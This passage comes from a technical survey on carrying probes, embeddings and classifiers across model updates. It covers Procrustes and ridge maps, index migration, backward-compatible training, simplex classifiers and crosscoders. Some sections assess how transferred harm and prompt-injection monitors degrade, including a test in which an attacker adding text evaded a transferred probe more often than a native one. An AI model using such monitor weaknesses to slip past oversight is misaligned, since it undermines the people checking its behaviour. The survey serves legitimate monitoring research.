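To separate two causes of the loss, Alpman and Altun compared each old probe's scores on the old model with the new model's labels, without using a map. The AUC had already fallen to 0.70. The difference in labels therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the loss, which no map could recover. The rest came from moving the probe. For mean-shift probes, the AUC fell less, from 0.78 to 0.71, and most of the loss seemed to come from the move. The split is uncertain because the results cover only 32 claims and four models.

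Chaining maps is also risky. An owner whose labels date from two models ago might map from the first model to the second, then from the second to the third. Across five tasks, the median chain kept 96% to 99.9% of the above-chance AUC of a direct transfer, but the worst kept 47%. A readout that has to last through many updates will eventually be affected by such cases.

Transferred probes also did poorly on long documents, though probably not because of the map. On documents of about 4,000 tokens containing hidden instructions, they scored 0.72 to 0.76, while native probes trained on the same short prompts scored 0.77. But when an attacker had 20 tries at adding text to evade the probe, the transferred probe caught 50% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 83% for a native probe.

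### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

In Alpman and Altun's tests, the map that best reproduced the reference activations did not give the highest probe AUC. The fit below is the average cosine between predicted and actual activations on reference sentences not used to fit the map, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The AUC is for mean-shift probes, over the four test sets and all 30 pairs.

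| Map, fitted on 600 sentences | Fit | AUC after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 |
| Rotation after equalising the variance of all directions | 0.68 | 0.851 |
| Rotation plus a small neural correction | 0.66 | 0.853 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.846 |
| Kernel ridge, a curved version of ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.827 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 |

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two models represent everything identically, so that the right map leaves each activation alone. The reference sentences vary a lot along the first direction, with a variance of 10, and very little along the second, with a variance of 0.1. In this case ridge regression multiplies each direction by

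variance / (variance + λ)

With λ = 1, the factors are 10/11 = 0.909 and 0.1/1.1 = 0.091. A probe that uses both directions equally has w = (1, 1), at 45° to the first axis. The ridge map changes it to (0.909, 0.091), at less than 6° to that axis, a turn of about 39°. If the noise is the same in both directions, then by the cosine rule the probe keeps 77% of its separation, whereas a Procrustes rotation would have kept all of it.

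The damage barely lowers the measure of fit, because the second direction holds only 1% of the variation in the reference sentences. The ridge map still reproduces 98% of the total. In this example λ = 1 is a poor choice, since λ = 0 would fit perfectly. In real models, however, the low-variance directions correspond worst, so guessing close to the average reduces the error there. Ridge regression does this by shrinking those directions, whereas a rotation cannot shrink them.

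Alpman and Altun measured the same effect with 20,000 reference sentences. Ridge regression kept 88% of the strength in the top quarter of directions and 12% in the bottom quarter. The top quarter held 97% of the variation in SQuAD text, but 40% of the native MATH-500 probe lay outside it. The average cosine between transferred and native probes was 0.09 after the ridge map and 0.43 after Procrustes.

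With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression did only slightly worse than Procrustes, reaching an AUC of 0.870 against 0.891. On MATH-500, a Procrustes probe can have a cosine of only 0.13 with the native probe and still keep about 95% of its above-chance AUC. The advantage of Procrustes also depends on the reference text. When the reference inputs were unlabelled prompts like those in the test, a ridge regression that predicted the old probe's score directly did as well as Procrustes.

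Relative representations did less well in this comparison. Over the four test sets, transferred logistic probes had a typical AUC of 0.82 with Procrustes, 0.75 with similarities at one layer, and 0.71 with similarities at every layer. The all-layer method avoids having to choose a layer. It comes from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, which reports more favourable results. There, probes transferred between models of very different sizes in the same family and still worked when the prompt changed. But transfer was weaker for some target models that did the task poorly, and it occasionally failed even though the target model still contained the property.

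### The same method in search

The owner of a search index can leave the stored embeddings alone and map each new query into the old space. Vejendla (2025) tested this in *Drift-Adapter* on collections of one million texts or images, fitting the maps on 20,000 stored items that both models had embedded. Vejendla measured *recall*, here the share of the new model's ten nearest items that the search returned, relative to a fully re-embedded index.

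Without a map, recall on text was 59% to 72% of the full result. A Procrustes rotation raised it to 95% to 97%, and a small neural network raised it to 98% to 99%. In a harder upgrade, from averaged GloVe word vectors to a modern embedding model, the network reached only 71.5%.

The neural map performed better here, although it performed worse in the probe experiments. That may be because the training pairs came from the collection the index searches. The map also had to place whole embeddings near the right neighbours, so the directions with the most variation mattered most, whereas a probe depends on one direction, which may vary very little in the reference text.

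In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a map is worth having only if it beats the old model, because the owner can keep using the old model for queries while the old index is in service. In one of their upgrades, the old model found 83.35% of the passages that people had judged relevant, and the new one found 88.05%. A map therefore has to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model. The Procrustes map reached 47%, and the best of five types of map reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, maps beat the old model on only one, an upgrade within the Qwen family, and by less than half a percentage point.

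The two papers' results differ widely, partly because their tests differed. Vejendla used documents as queries and measured agreement with the new model. Zhao and colleagues used questions and counted relevant passages, which is closer to what search engine users care about.

They also object that if the owner means to retire the old index, mapping the queries only postpones running every document through the new model. Vejendla makes the same point. So the choice between methods is about when to do that work and how good the search is in the meantime.

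Zhao and colleagues found a better interim method than mapping. The old index retrieves, say, 50 candidates for each query, and the new model embeds any it has not already embedded, then ranks them all. In the upgrade above, this came within 0.23 percentage points of the new model's recall after embedding 26% of the collection. The drawback is that a query may have to wait for its candidates to be embedded, which took 31 to 187 milliseconds for 50 passages on one graphics card.

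The owner can estimate the work in advance. If m queries each nominate K of N documents, the expected share of the collection to embed is at most

1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ

For 6,980 queries, 50 candidates per query and a million passages, that is 29.5%. The measured shares were lower, at 25% to 27%, because some passages are candidates for many queries. In the full collection of 8.8 million passages, the candidates for the same queries made up less than 4%.

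A map can, however, be worthwhile for an owner who never intends to finish the migration. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (Byun, 2026) describes an upgrade from the image-and-text model CLIP to a much stronger model, UniME, that kept CLIP's stored embeddings. Given an image, the old system ranked a correct caption first 69.8% of the time. A network trained only to reproduce the old embeddings did worse, at 63.4%. Byun's version reached 77.8%, about half the improvement from a full re-embedding, which reached 86.5%.

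Byun's network is also trained to preserve the new model's distances and angles between items. Without the distance term, the figure drops to 71.7%. As with ridge regression, matching the target as closely as possible can discard information the task needs. The large gap between the old and new models probably helped too, since it left the map more room to outperform the old model.

### When a linear map should exist

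So far the case for linear maps has been that they often work. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that under certain conditions one must exist. Their theorem covers models that choose an output y for an input x with probability

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

where f(x) is the final representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for each possible output. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers all have this form. The theorem says that if two such models make identical predictions, and their outputs are varied enough, then f′(x) = A·f(x) for some invertible matrix A.

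The proof is short. Take two possible outputs, y₁ and y₂. Since both models give them the same probabilities, they also agree on the logarithm of the ratio:

(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x)

If the representation has M numbers, we need M such equations from different pairs of outputs. We put the differences between output vectors in the columns of two matrices, L′ for one model and L for the other, so the equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If L′ and L are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L·L′⁻¹)ᵀ. "Varied enough" means that both matrices are invertible, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand numbers in its representation easily has that many.

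Under these conditions a linear readout can be carried over exactly, because some set of weights on f′ gives the same scores that w gave on f. But the theorem is of limited help with actual updates. It covers only the final representation, and most probes are trained on earlier layers. It allows A to stretch some directions and shrink others, which a rotation cannot undo, so it does not explain why Procrustes does so well. It also requires identical predictions, but most updates are meant to change them.

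*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models with nearly identical predictions need not have representations that are close to linearly related. In the paper's construction, a classifier arranges its classes in clusters around a circle, with each cluster pointing towards its own label's vector g(y). A second classifier uses the same circle but swaps the places of some classes, together with their label vectors. Both classifiers assign each input the same label. Their predictions differ only in the small probabilities given to the wrong labels, and those probabilities shrink towards zero as the label vectors get longer. Yet for suitable swaps, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

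Nielsen and colleagues checked this numerically. As they lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear correlation between the representations stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

Two training runs of the same image classifier showed something similar. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, but their representations had a linear correlation of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the two classifiers' predictions were not especially close and each representation had only two numbers. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

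A stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar representations. It compares the logarithms of all the probabilities, so differences among very unlikely outputs count too. If two models are within ε on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in the representation and a dissimilarity of 1 means unrelated. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, this bound is informative only if ε is below 1/8,192. Matching answers or benchmark scores are therefore a poor reason to trust a map in practice.

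### When a successful map misleads

A map can also work when the two representations don't hold similar information. In *model stitching*, researchers join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained map. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that good performance by the joined network does not establish that the two networks represent similar information, though many have concluded that it does. Smith and colleagues successfully stitched together models with very different biases. They could also stitch models trained on other tasks and other kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers.

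Clustered noise suggests how this is possible. If the inputs already fall into separate groups, a trained map only has to send each group to a place where the upper layers give the right answer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) therefore calls training the stitch on the final output too forgiving. Matching the activations directly is too strict, because it also penalises differences that don't affect the upper layers' output. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), structural measures of similarity can also react strongly to differences that don't affect the network's behaviour, and can miss changes that badly hurt its performance.

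A Procrustes map for a probe is less able than a stitch to produce a misleadingly good result, because it is fitted to neutral sentences without labels and so cannot learn where the harmful requests ought to go. It can still connect two models that rely on different cues. Suppose the old model recognises cows by their shape and the new one mostly by the grass around them. A transferred cow detector would do very well on ordinary photographs but fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to the fact that standard stitching does not test which changes in the input each model is invariant to.

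A harm probe can respond to alarming words rather than to actual harm. Alpman and Altun tested their prompt-injection probes for this on 100 harmless prompts full of trigger words. The transferred probes flagged none of them, while two text-only classifiers flagged 22% and 43%. The researchers wrote these prompts themselves, with help from an AI system, so real traffic may be harder.

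## Training the new model to stay compatible

Instead of fitting a map after training, whoever trains the new model can train it to produce representations that work with the old readout. Most work on this concerns image search, where the aim is to avoid backfilling, which means recomputing every stored embedding with the new model. With billions of images, backfilling can be so expensive that an operator doesn't update the model at all. It may also be impossible if the operator had to delete the original images for privacy reasons. *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues, 2021) describes another obstacle. If phones store only embeddings while a server stores the encrypted photos, each phone would have to download every photo again to recompute the embeddings.

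### What compatibility requires

Let φ_old(x) and φ_new(x) be the old and new embeddings of an image x, and let D be a distance between embeddings. In these symbols, the strict form of compatibility that Shen and colleagues defined is two inequalities, which must hold for every query x and stored image z. If x and z belong to the same class,

D(φ_new(x), φ_old(z)) ≤ D(φ_old(x), φ_old(z))

and if they belong to different classes,

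D(φ_new(x), φ_old(z)) ≥ D(φ_old(x), φ_old(z))

Switching to the new model for queries must never push a right match further away or bring a wrong one closer.

Nobody can check every pair in a large collection, so researchers use a weaker test, the *empirical compatibility criterion*, which requires that queries embedded by the new model give better results on the old index than queries embedded by the old model.

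The definition and the test can disagree. An unchanged copy of the old model satisfies both inequalities but fails the test, because it is no better. A new model can also pass the test while breaking an inequality. Suppose the old query was at a distance of 0.3 from the right match and 0.5 from a wrong one, and the new query is at 0.4 and 0.9. The new query is farther from the right match, which breaks an inequality, but the right match is now easier to tell from the wrong one. In *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore require only that a new query lie closer to every stored image of its own class than to any image of another class.

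### The old classifier as a second loss

An embedding model for faces usually learns by classification. Its last layer, the classifier, has one list of weights per person, and training raises the score of the right person. After training, a search system needs only the embeddings. In *backward-compatible training*, Shen and colleagues put the old classifier to use again:

1. Give the new model a classifier of its own for everyone in the new training data.
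2. Freeze the old classifier and feed it the new model's embeddings as well.
3. For people the old classifier never learned, create weights by averaging the old model's embeddings of their photos.
4. Train the new model to reduce

loss = L(new classifier, φ_new) + λ·L(old classifier, φ_new)

where L is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is small only if the old classifier recognises people from their new embeddings. The old embeddings of a person cluster around that person's old weights, so the new embeddings end up in roughly the same place. The old classifier is itself a readout, with one output per person, and the new model learns under the condition that this readout keeps working.

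Shen and colleagues trained an old model on half of the 59,000 people in a face dataset and new models on all of them. The table gives the share of people that each combination identified in a separate benchmark, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Model for queries | Model for the index | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, with a penalty on squared distance from the old embeddings | Old | 0.5% |
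| New, with the frozen classifier | Old | 67.2% |
| New, with the frozen classifier and averaged weights for new people | Old | 70.7% |
| New, trained independently | New | 76.9% |

The best compatible model achieved about 65% of the improvement of a full backfill, without re-embedding any photos. It is surprising that the squared-distance penalty failed, since it directly trains the new model to match the old embeddings. Shen and colleagues suspect that the penalty is too local and too restrictive. Ramanujan and colleagues later found that the same squared distance worked best for fitting a map between two finished models. The penalty may therefore have failed because one network had to copy the old embeddings and improve on them at the same time.

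The frozen classifier did not always work either. When the old model was trained with a plain softmax loss and the new one with a loss that puts a margin between classes, searching the old index with the new model's queries identified 45.5% of people, compared with 54.2% with the old model's queries. When the new model's embeddings could not contain negative numbers, its queries identified only 17.7%.

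Compatibility can also pass down a chain of versions, with some loss. Shen and colleagues trained three models on 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, using the previous model's classifier to train the second and third. On the first model's index, the first model identified 22.6% of people, the second 39.0% and the third 36.1%. The third model was the best of the three on its own index, but it had never trained against the first model's classifier.

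### What compatibility costs the new model

When the whole index was re-embedded, the best compatible face model identified 74.4% of people, compared with 76.9% for the independently trained model. Some loss is expected because a new model that must put each class where the old model put it cannot separate classes that the old model placed almost together. Zhou and colleagues show this with two landmarks that were almost indistinguishable in an old model's embeddings and stayed that way in a strictly aligned new model.

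Ramanujan and colleagues argue that perfect direct compatibility conflicts with the goal of learning better features. In their example, an old model that only has to tell red objects from blue ones can ignore shape. If the new model must also tell circles from squares, its embeddings have to encode a distinction that the old ones lack.

Zhou and colleagues reply by relaxing the target. They take each class's average old embedding, its *prototype*, and push it away from its nearest neighbours before aligning the new model to it. For the prototype p of one class, with neighbours p₁, p₂, … and similarities s₁, s₂, …, the push is

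r = [s₁(p − p₁) + s₂(p − p₂) + …] / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

so the most similar neighbours push hardest. For two prototypes 10° apart on a circle, applying this push in full to both would widen the angle to about 29°. Their method also takes account of which classes lie close together in the new model, and updates the pushes during training. A second version learns the pushes by optimisation. On landmark and product images, both versions improved the new model's own accuracy without lowering its accuracy on the old index.

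This helps only if the old embeddings still separate the classes a little. For a distinction that they lack altogether, Ramanujan and colleagues propose *forward-compatible training*, which prepares for the next update while the old model is still in use:

1. Along with the old model, train a second network ψ without labels, so that it captures general features of images rather than only those the current task needs.
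2. For each stored image, keep this *side information* ψ(x) next to the embedding φ_old(x).
3. Train the next model with no constraint at all.
4. Fit a small network h that predicts φ_new(x) from φ_old(x) and ψ(x), and use it to convert the whole index.

In the example of the coloured shapes, ψ would ideally record shape. The new model loses no accuracy, and the conversion takes far less computation than a backfill because it doesn't process the images again. Compared with backward-compatible training, accuracy on the old gallery was higher by 18.1% on ImageNet, 5.4% on a set of scenes and 8.3% on faces. However, every image needs extra storage from the day it is added, and the side information may lack what the next model needs.

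### Extra dimensions, near-rotations and training in turns

Another way to make room for new features is to lengthen the embedding. BT², a method from 2023, keeps part of the new embedding compatible with the old space and puts information that does not fit into added dimensions. The operator pads each old embedding with zeros. When the system compares a new query with old items, it compares the query's added values only with zeros, so they cannot change the order of those items. Comparisons between two new embeddings use every dimension. The drawback is that the embedding grows with each update.

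Another option is a near-orthogonal map, a compromise between a Procrustes rotation and an unrestricted linear map. λ-Orth, a method from 2025, learns one map from the new space to the old and another in the opposite direction, and penalizes departures from the rotation condition WᵀW = I for a map W. If W scales every direction by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, for instance, it changes distances by at most 10%.

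In *RELAY*, Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026) compared both methods with their own, which trains a search system's query and document encoders in turn. RELAY first trains the new query encoder against the old stored embeddings. It then freezes that encoder and trains the new document encoder against it, so one query embedding can search both old and new documents while the backfill runs. Compatibility with the old index is needed only until the backfill finishes, after which the operator can train the query encoder again against the new documents alone.

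The table shows how often the right image came first in text-to-image searches, averaged over two datasets. One upgrade is from CLIP to the 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen embedding model, and the other is from that version to the 8-billion-parameter one.

| Method | CLIP to Qwen 2B: old index | After full backfill | Qwen 2B to 8B: old index | After full backfill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
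| Old system | 50.1% | – | 61.1% | – |
| New model, no constraint | 0.1% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| BT² | 61.3% | 72.3% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| λ-Orth | 52.1% | 71.8% | 66.7% | 74.9% |
| RELAY | 59.7% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 75.6% |

In these upgrades, all three methods improved on the old system before the operator had re-embedded any images, and in the end they lost at most 1.5 percentage points of the new model's accuracy. RELAY lost almost none in the larger upgrade. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt BT² from classification to this task.

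Accuracy can collapse partway through a migration even if it is good at the start and end. When BT² had re-embedded 10% of the images in the CLIP upgrade, its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 13.8%. The system could still rank the old images among themselves and the new ones among themselves, but the two groups' scores were on different scales, so one group crowded out the other in the combined ranking. This mismatch is another form of the harm probes' threshold problem. Wang and colleagues fixed it without changing any embeddings. For each group, they fitted an increasing function that converts raw scores into estimates of relevance, and accuracy at the 10% point returned to 61.4%.

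### Blending old and new queries

An operator who can run both models on each query has a way to avoid the trade-off without any compatible training. Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026), in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*, rotate the new model's query into the old space and blend it with the old model's query. With u for the old query, v for the rotated new one and θ for the angle between them, the blended query is

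q = [sin((1 − α)θ)·u + sin(αθ)·v] / sin θ

As α goes from 0 to 1, q moves at a constant rate along the arc from u to v. An intermediate point works better than either end when the ideal query direction, projected onto the plane of u and v, falls between the two vectors.

Across 90 tests on five pairs of image-and-text models, the blend passed the empirical criterion 85 times and rotation alone 45 times. In one upgrade from CLIP to the stronger SigLIP2, the old system found a correct caption first for 40.6% of images, the rotated query for 42.8% and the blend for 51.0%. A complete backfill would have given 69.3%, so most of the possible improvement still depended on re-embedding. The exact curve used for blending matters little, because a simple midpoint did about as well on average. In the two Qwen-to-Qwen upgrades that Wang and colleagues tested, the rotated query did best on the development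 data without any blending.

Ricci and colleagues also counted the queries that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the share that improved minus the share that got worse, so a gain of 5 points can mean that 5% improved and none got worse, or that 15% improved and 10% got worse. Both cases count the same under the empirical criterion, but they would be very different for a harm monitor.

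### Fixing each class's place in advance

Training each version against the previous one lets errors build up, as in the chain of three face models. A research group at the University of Florence avoids this by fixing a position for every class before training any model, then training all versions towards those positions.

The places are the corners of a regular *simplex*, a shape whose corners are all equally far from each other. In the plane it is an equilateral triangle, which has room for three classes:

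```
   B (−0.5, 0.87)
     \
      \
       O -------- A (1, 0)
      /
     /
   C (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The classifier's weights point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners A, B and C, so any two are 120° apart. Training never changes these weights, so the network can reduce its loss only by moving embeddings, for example pictures of cats towards A and pictures of dogs towards B. Even if C has no class yet, the loss counts it as a wrong answer, which keeps cats and dogs away from it. A later model can then put birds at C without disturbing the other two classes. The Florence group calls such a representation *stationary*.

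With an ordinary classifier, the existing classes would have to make room. Two classes ideally sit opposite each other, 180° apart, so adding a third turns each of them by 30°. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, give the general formula for growth from C to C′ classes:

cos θ = √[ (C − 1)/C · C′/(C′ − 1) ]

Going from 100 classes to 200 turns each old one by only about 4°.

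The simplex has a strict limit on the number of classes. Suppose K directions of length 1 all have the same cosine c with one another, and add up to zero because the shape is centred. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and setting this to zero gives

c = −1/(K − 1)

Since the K directions add up to zero, any one of them can be computed from the others, and they span K − 1 dimensions. A representation with d numbers therefore has room for d + 1 classes. To reserve places for 22,000 classes in a face recognition experiment, the Florence group needed embeddings of 21,999 numbers.

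### The stationarity theorem

*A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, June 2026) proves that stationary representations are compatible under certain assumptions. The theorem covers two models trained one after the other with the same fixed simplex classifier. The later model has more classes than the earlier one, and some corners of the simplex are still unassigned. The embeddings of each class fill a round cap on the sphere, centred on the class's corner. If every cap shrinks when the model is updated, both of Shen's inequalities hold on average.

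The proof also treats features as unconstrained, meaning it assumes the network can place each embedding wherever the loss is lowest. This makes it possible to study one pair of classes in isolation. The average distances have no closed formula in this setting, so Biondi and colleagues estimated them for a range of dimensions by drawing random points from the caps. An earlier version from 2024 used straight-line distance and established only the inequality for images of the same class.

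In October 2026 Ricci and colleagues derived the result algebraically, and their argument makes the role of each assumption clear. Let the embeddings of a class scatter evenly around the direction of its corner. Their average then points in that direction and has a length r between 0 and 1, which is closer to 1 for a tighter cluster. (They use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere.) For two independent embeddings from classes whose directions are an angle φ apart, the average cosine is the product of the two lengths and cos φ. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so the average distances are

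old query, old item: 1 − r_old · r_old · cos φ

new query, old item: 1 − r_new · r_old · cos φ

For two images of the same class, cos φ is 1, and the distance falls if r_new is larger than r_old. For images of different classes, the distance rises only if cos φ is negative, meaning the classes are more than 90° apart.

With three classes at 120°, r_old = 0.8 and r_new = 0.9, the average distance within a class falls from 0.36 to 0.28, and the distance between classes rises from 1.32 to 1.36. If the classes were only 60° apart, the distance between them would fall from 0.68 to 0.64, violating the second inequality. But the gap between wrong and right matches would still grow, from 0.32 to 0.36, so search would probably improve. This supports Zhou and colleagues' objection that the strict definition is stricter than search requires.

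The 90° condition limits any arrangement of classes, including the simplex, to d + 1 classes, because no more than d + 1 directions in d dimensions can all be over 90° apart. In the plane, for example, four directions divide 360° among them, so at least two are 90° apart or less. With 1,000 classes, the corners of the simplex are only 90.06° apart, and the update in the example would increase the distance between classes by less than 0.0001.

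The inequalities hold only on average, so particular pairs of images can violate them even when every assumption is met. An image search can tolerate these violations, but a monitor for rare events may fail on the inputs it was meant to catch.

### Results over many updates

In practice, fixing the corners was not enough. Biondi and colleagues fine-tuned a model through 16 versions, adding six classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures, each time. They tested every pair of older and newer versions against the empirical criterion. With the simplex loss alone, no pair passed. They had expected some difficulty because this loss controls only where each class's average lies. They added a *contrastive* loss, which trains an image's new embedding to be closer to the previous model's embedding of that image than other images' new embeddings are. With a weight of 0.9 on this loss and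 0.1 on the simplex loss, 90% of pairs passed. With the contrastive loss alone, 96% passed, but average accuracy was 43.0% instead of 47.6%.

In that experiment, compatibility came mainly from the pull towards the previous model, while the simplex loss improved accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, because fine-tuning on a few new classes at a time doesn't necessarily make the old classes tighter. But it means stationary corners alone don't guarantee compatibility in practice.

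The combined method preserved compatibility better than its rivals over longer sequences. After 31 versions, 49% of pairs passed on CIFAR-100, 77% on a subset of ImageNet and 60% on photographs of birds. Shen's method, adapted to the same setting, reached 8% on the birds and 1% or less on the other two datasets. On the birds, the simplex method's average accuracy was 5 points below plain fine-tuning after a single update but 3 points above it by the end. Small training steps preserved compatibility but made little use of the new data, while large steps reduced both compatibility and accuracy.

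The fixed corners seem most useful when a different model replaces the old one. Biondi and colleagues twice interrupted a sequence of 31 versions to bring in a better model trained from scratch. The simplex method passed 65% of comparisons, with an average accuracy of 67%. Methods without a simplex passed at most 1%, and their average accuracy stayed below 32%. A second simplex method, which used a simpler loss to pull the new model towards the old one, also gained accuracy from the replacements but passed only 21% of comparisons. The corners gave unrelated models a common frame, and the additional loss determined how well the models fitted it.

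Ricci and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers already provide such a frame. Training drives the output probabilities towards 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and those targets are the corners of a simplex. To turn the probabilities into an embedding, the operator subtracts their average from each one and scales the resulting vector to length 1. If a later model has more classes, the operator first drops the new classes' entries. The same approach works with the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities.

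Ricci and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with models trained independently, each on more classes than the last. The table gives the share of pairs that met the empirical criterion.

| Method | 2 versions | 5 versions | 20 versions | 50 versions | Average accuracy, 50 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen old classifier (Shen and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15.8% |
| Fixed simplex classifier | 100% | 0% | 12% | 11% | 23.5% |
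| Output probabilities | 100% | 90% | 52% | 39% | 19.4% |
| Raw class scores | 100% | 70% | 44% | 36% | 22.7% |

Compatibility after one update is weak evidence of compatibility after the fifth. But pass rates make some methods look better than they are, because the criterion compares each method with its own old model, and a weak old model is easier to beat. Over five versions on ImageNet, output probabilities passed all ten comparisons with an average accuracy of 35.2%. AdvBCT, which trains the new model adversarially to match the old embeddings, passed none but averaged 43.9%. An operator who only wants good search results might well prefer AdvBCT.

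The probabilities even made published models compatible when nobody had designed them to work together. Ricci and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet of 2012 to a much newer network. On ImageNet pictures, all ten comparisons passed with the probabilities, while none passed with the models' ordinary embeddings. All five models use the same list of 1,000 labels in the same order.

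### Concepts nobody listed beforehand

A fixed list of labels suits image classes, but no such list exists for most of what a language model represents. Still, Biondi and colleagues always tested on classes that were absent from training, and the versions' embeddings were compatible to some extent even for these. The embedding of an unfamiliar object depends on its resemblance to familiar ones, so if the embeddings of familiar objects stay in place, its embedding tends to stay in place too.

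But an embedding that records only how much an image resembles each listed class loses information about unlisted concepts. When Ricci and colleagues used the five ImageNet classifiers to search photographs of places, output probabilities passed 90% of the compatibility comparisons, with an average accuracy of 15.9%. Raw class scores, which retain more variation within each class, passed only 20% but averaged 21.4% accuracy.

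The simplex also suits image classes better than concepts such as harm or honesty, because each picture in these datasets has exactly one label, whereas a request can be both harmful and dishonest. A simplex in a layer with 4,096 numbers has 4,097 corners, and it is unclear whether that would be enough. Reserved corners leave space for later concepts, but somebody still has to notice a new concept, assign it a corner and collect labelled examples. Forward-compatible training is the only one of these methods that prepares for needs nobody has identified yet. However, Ramanujan and colleagues call learning good side information an open-ended problem, and the network that supplies it can learn only from data available when the old model was trained.

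The frozen-classifier loss needs the least adaptation. A developer could freeze a harm probe and add its error on labelled requests to the next model's training loss, but the probe would then shape the model as well as read it, which brings its own risks. None of the experiments here tried this, since they all concern searches for images, faces or captions. The loss would also enforce the probe's mistakes. If the old probe responds partly to alarming words, as Tsatsos's probes did, the loss would push the new model to represent harmless requests containing such words as the old model did, unless the labelled examples include enough of these requests to correct the problem.

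Ricci and colleagues also require each label to keep its definition from one version to the next. If only the order of the labels has changed, the operator can correct it, but a new definition breaks the correspondence that compatibility depends on. They warn that keeping old representations in use can preserve old biases, and suggest that a full re-embedding may be better after an update meant to correct a bias or redefine a class.

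## Tracking features from checkpoint to checkpoint

A readout can keep the same AUC after an update even though it now depends on something different, and if the AUC falls, researchers can't tell why from the AUC alone. To find out, they break the representation into *features* and follow each one from checkpoint to checkpoint. A feature is a direction in activation space that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing in the input, such as a plural noun or a request for dangerous instructions.

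### Dictionaries of features

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, learns features from activations without labels. It encodes a representation x as a long list f, with one entry per feature, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(E·x + e)

x̂ = D·f + g

Here E and D are matrices, e and g are constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Column i of D is the direction of feature i, written dᵢ, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature *fires*. Training minimises

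‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once, so only a few features, perhaps 100 out of tens of thousands, fire on any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly.

Two dictionaries trained separately are hard to compare. Feature 512 in one has no relation to feature 512 in the other, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching them is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random starts learn partly different features. A *crosscoder* avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together. For each checkpoint c, with representation x_c of the same token,

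f = ReLU(Σ E_c·x_c + e)

x̂_c = D_c·f + g_c

and the loss adds up the rebuilding errors and the penalties over all the checkpoints. Each token gets a single list f, but each feature has its own direction in every checkpoint. If a checkpoint has no use for a feature, the penalty shrinks that feature's direction there towards zero. The usual way to class a feature therefore compares lengths:

relative norm = ‖dᵢ,new‖ / (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

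A value near 0.5 means the checkpoints share the feature, a value near 1 means it is new, and a value near 0 means it is lost. The cut-offs are conventions. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use a similar scale and count a feature as chat-only if its direction in the base model is at most a fifth as long as in the chat model. They count it as shared if the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer one.

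### From word fragments to grammar

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. It selected checkpoints where the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement, or its activations, had changed noticeably. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. The OLMo checkpoints ranged from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens, and those of the multilingual model BLOOM from 550 million to 341 billion.

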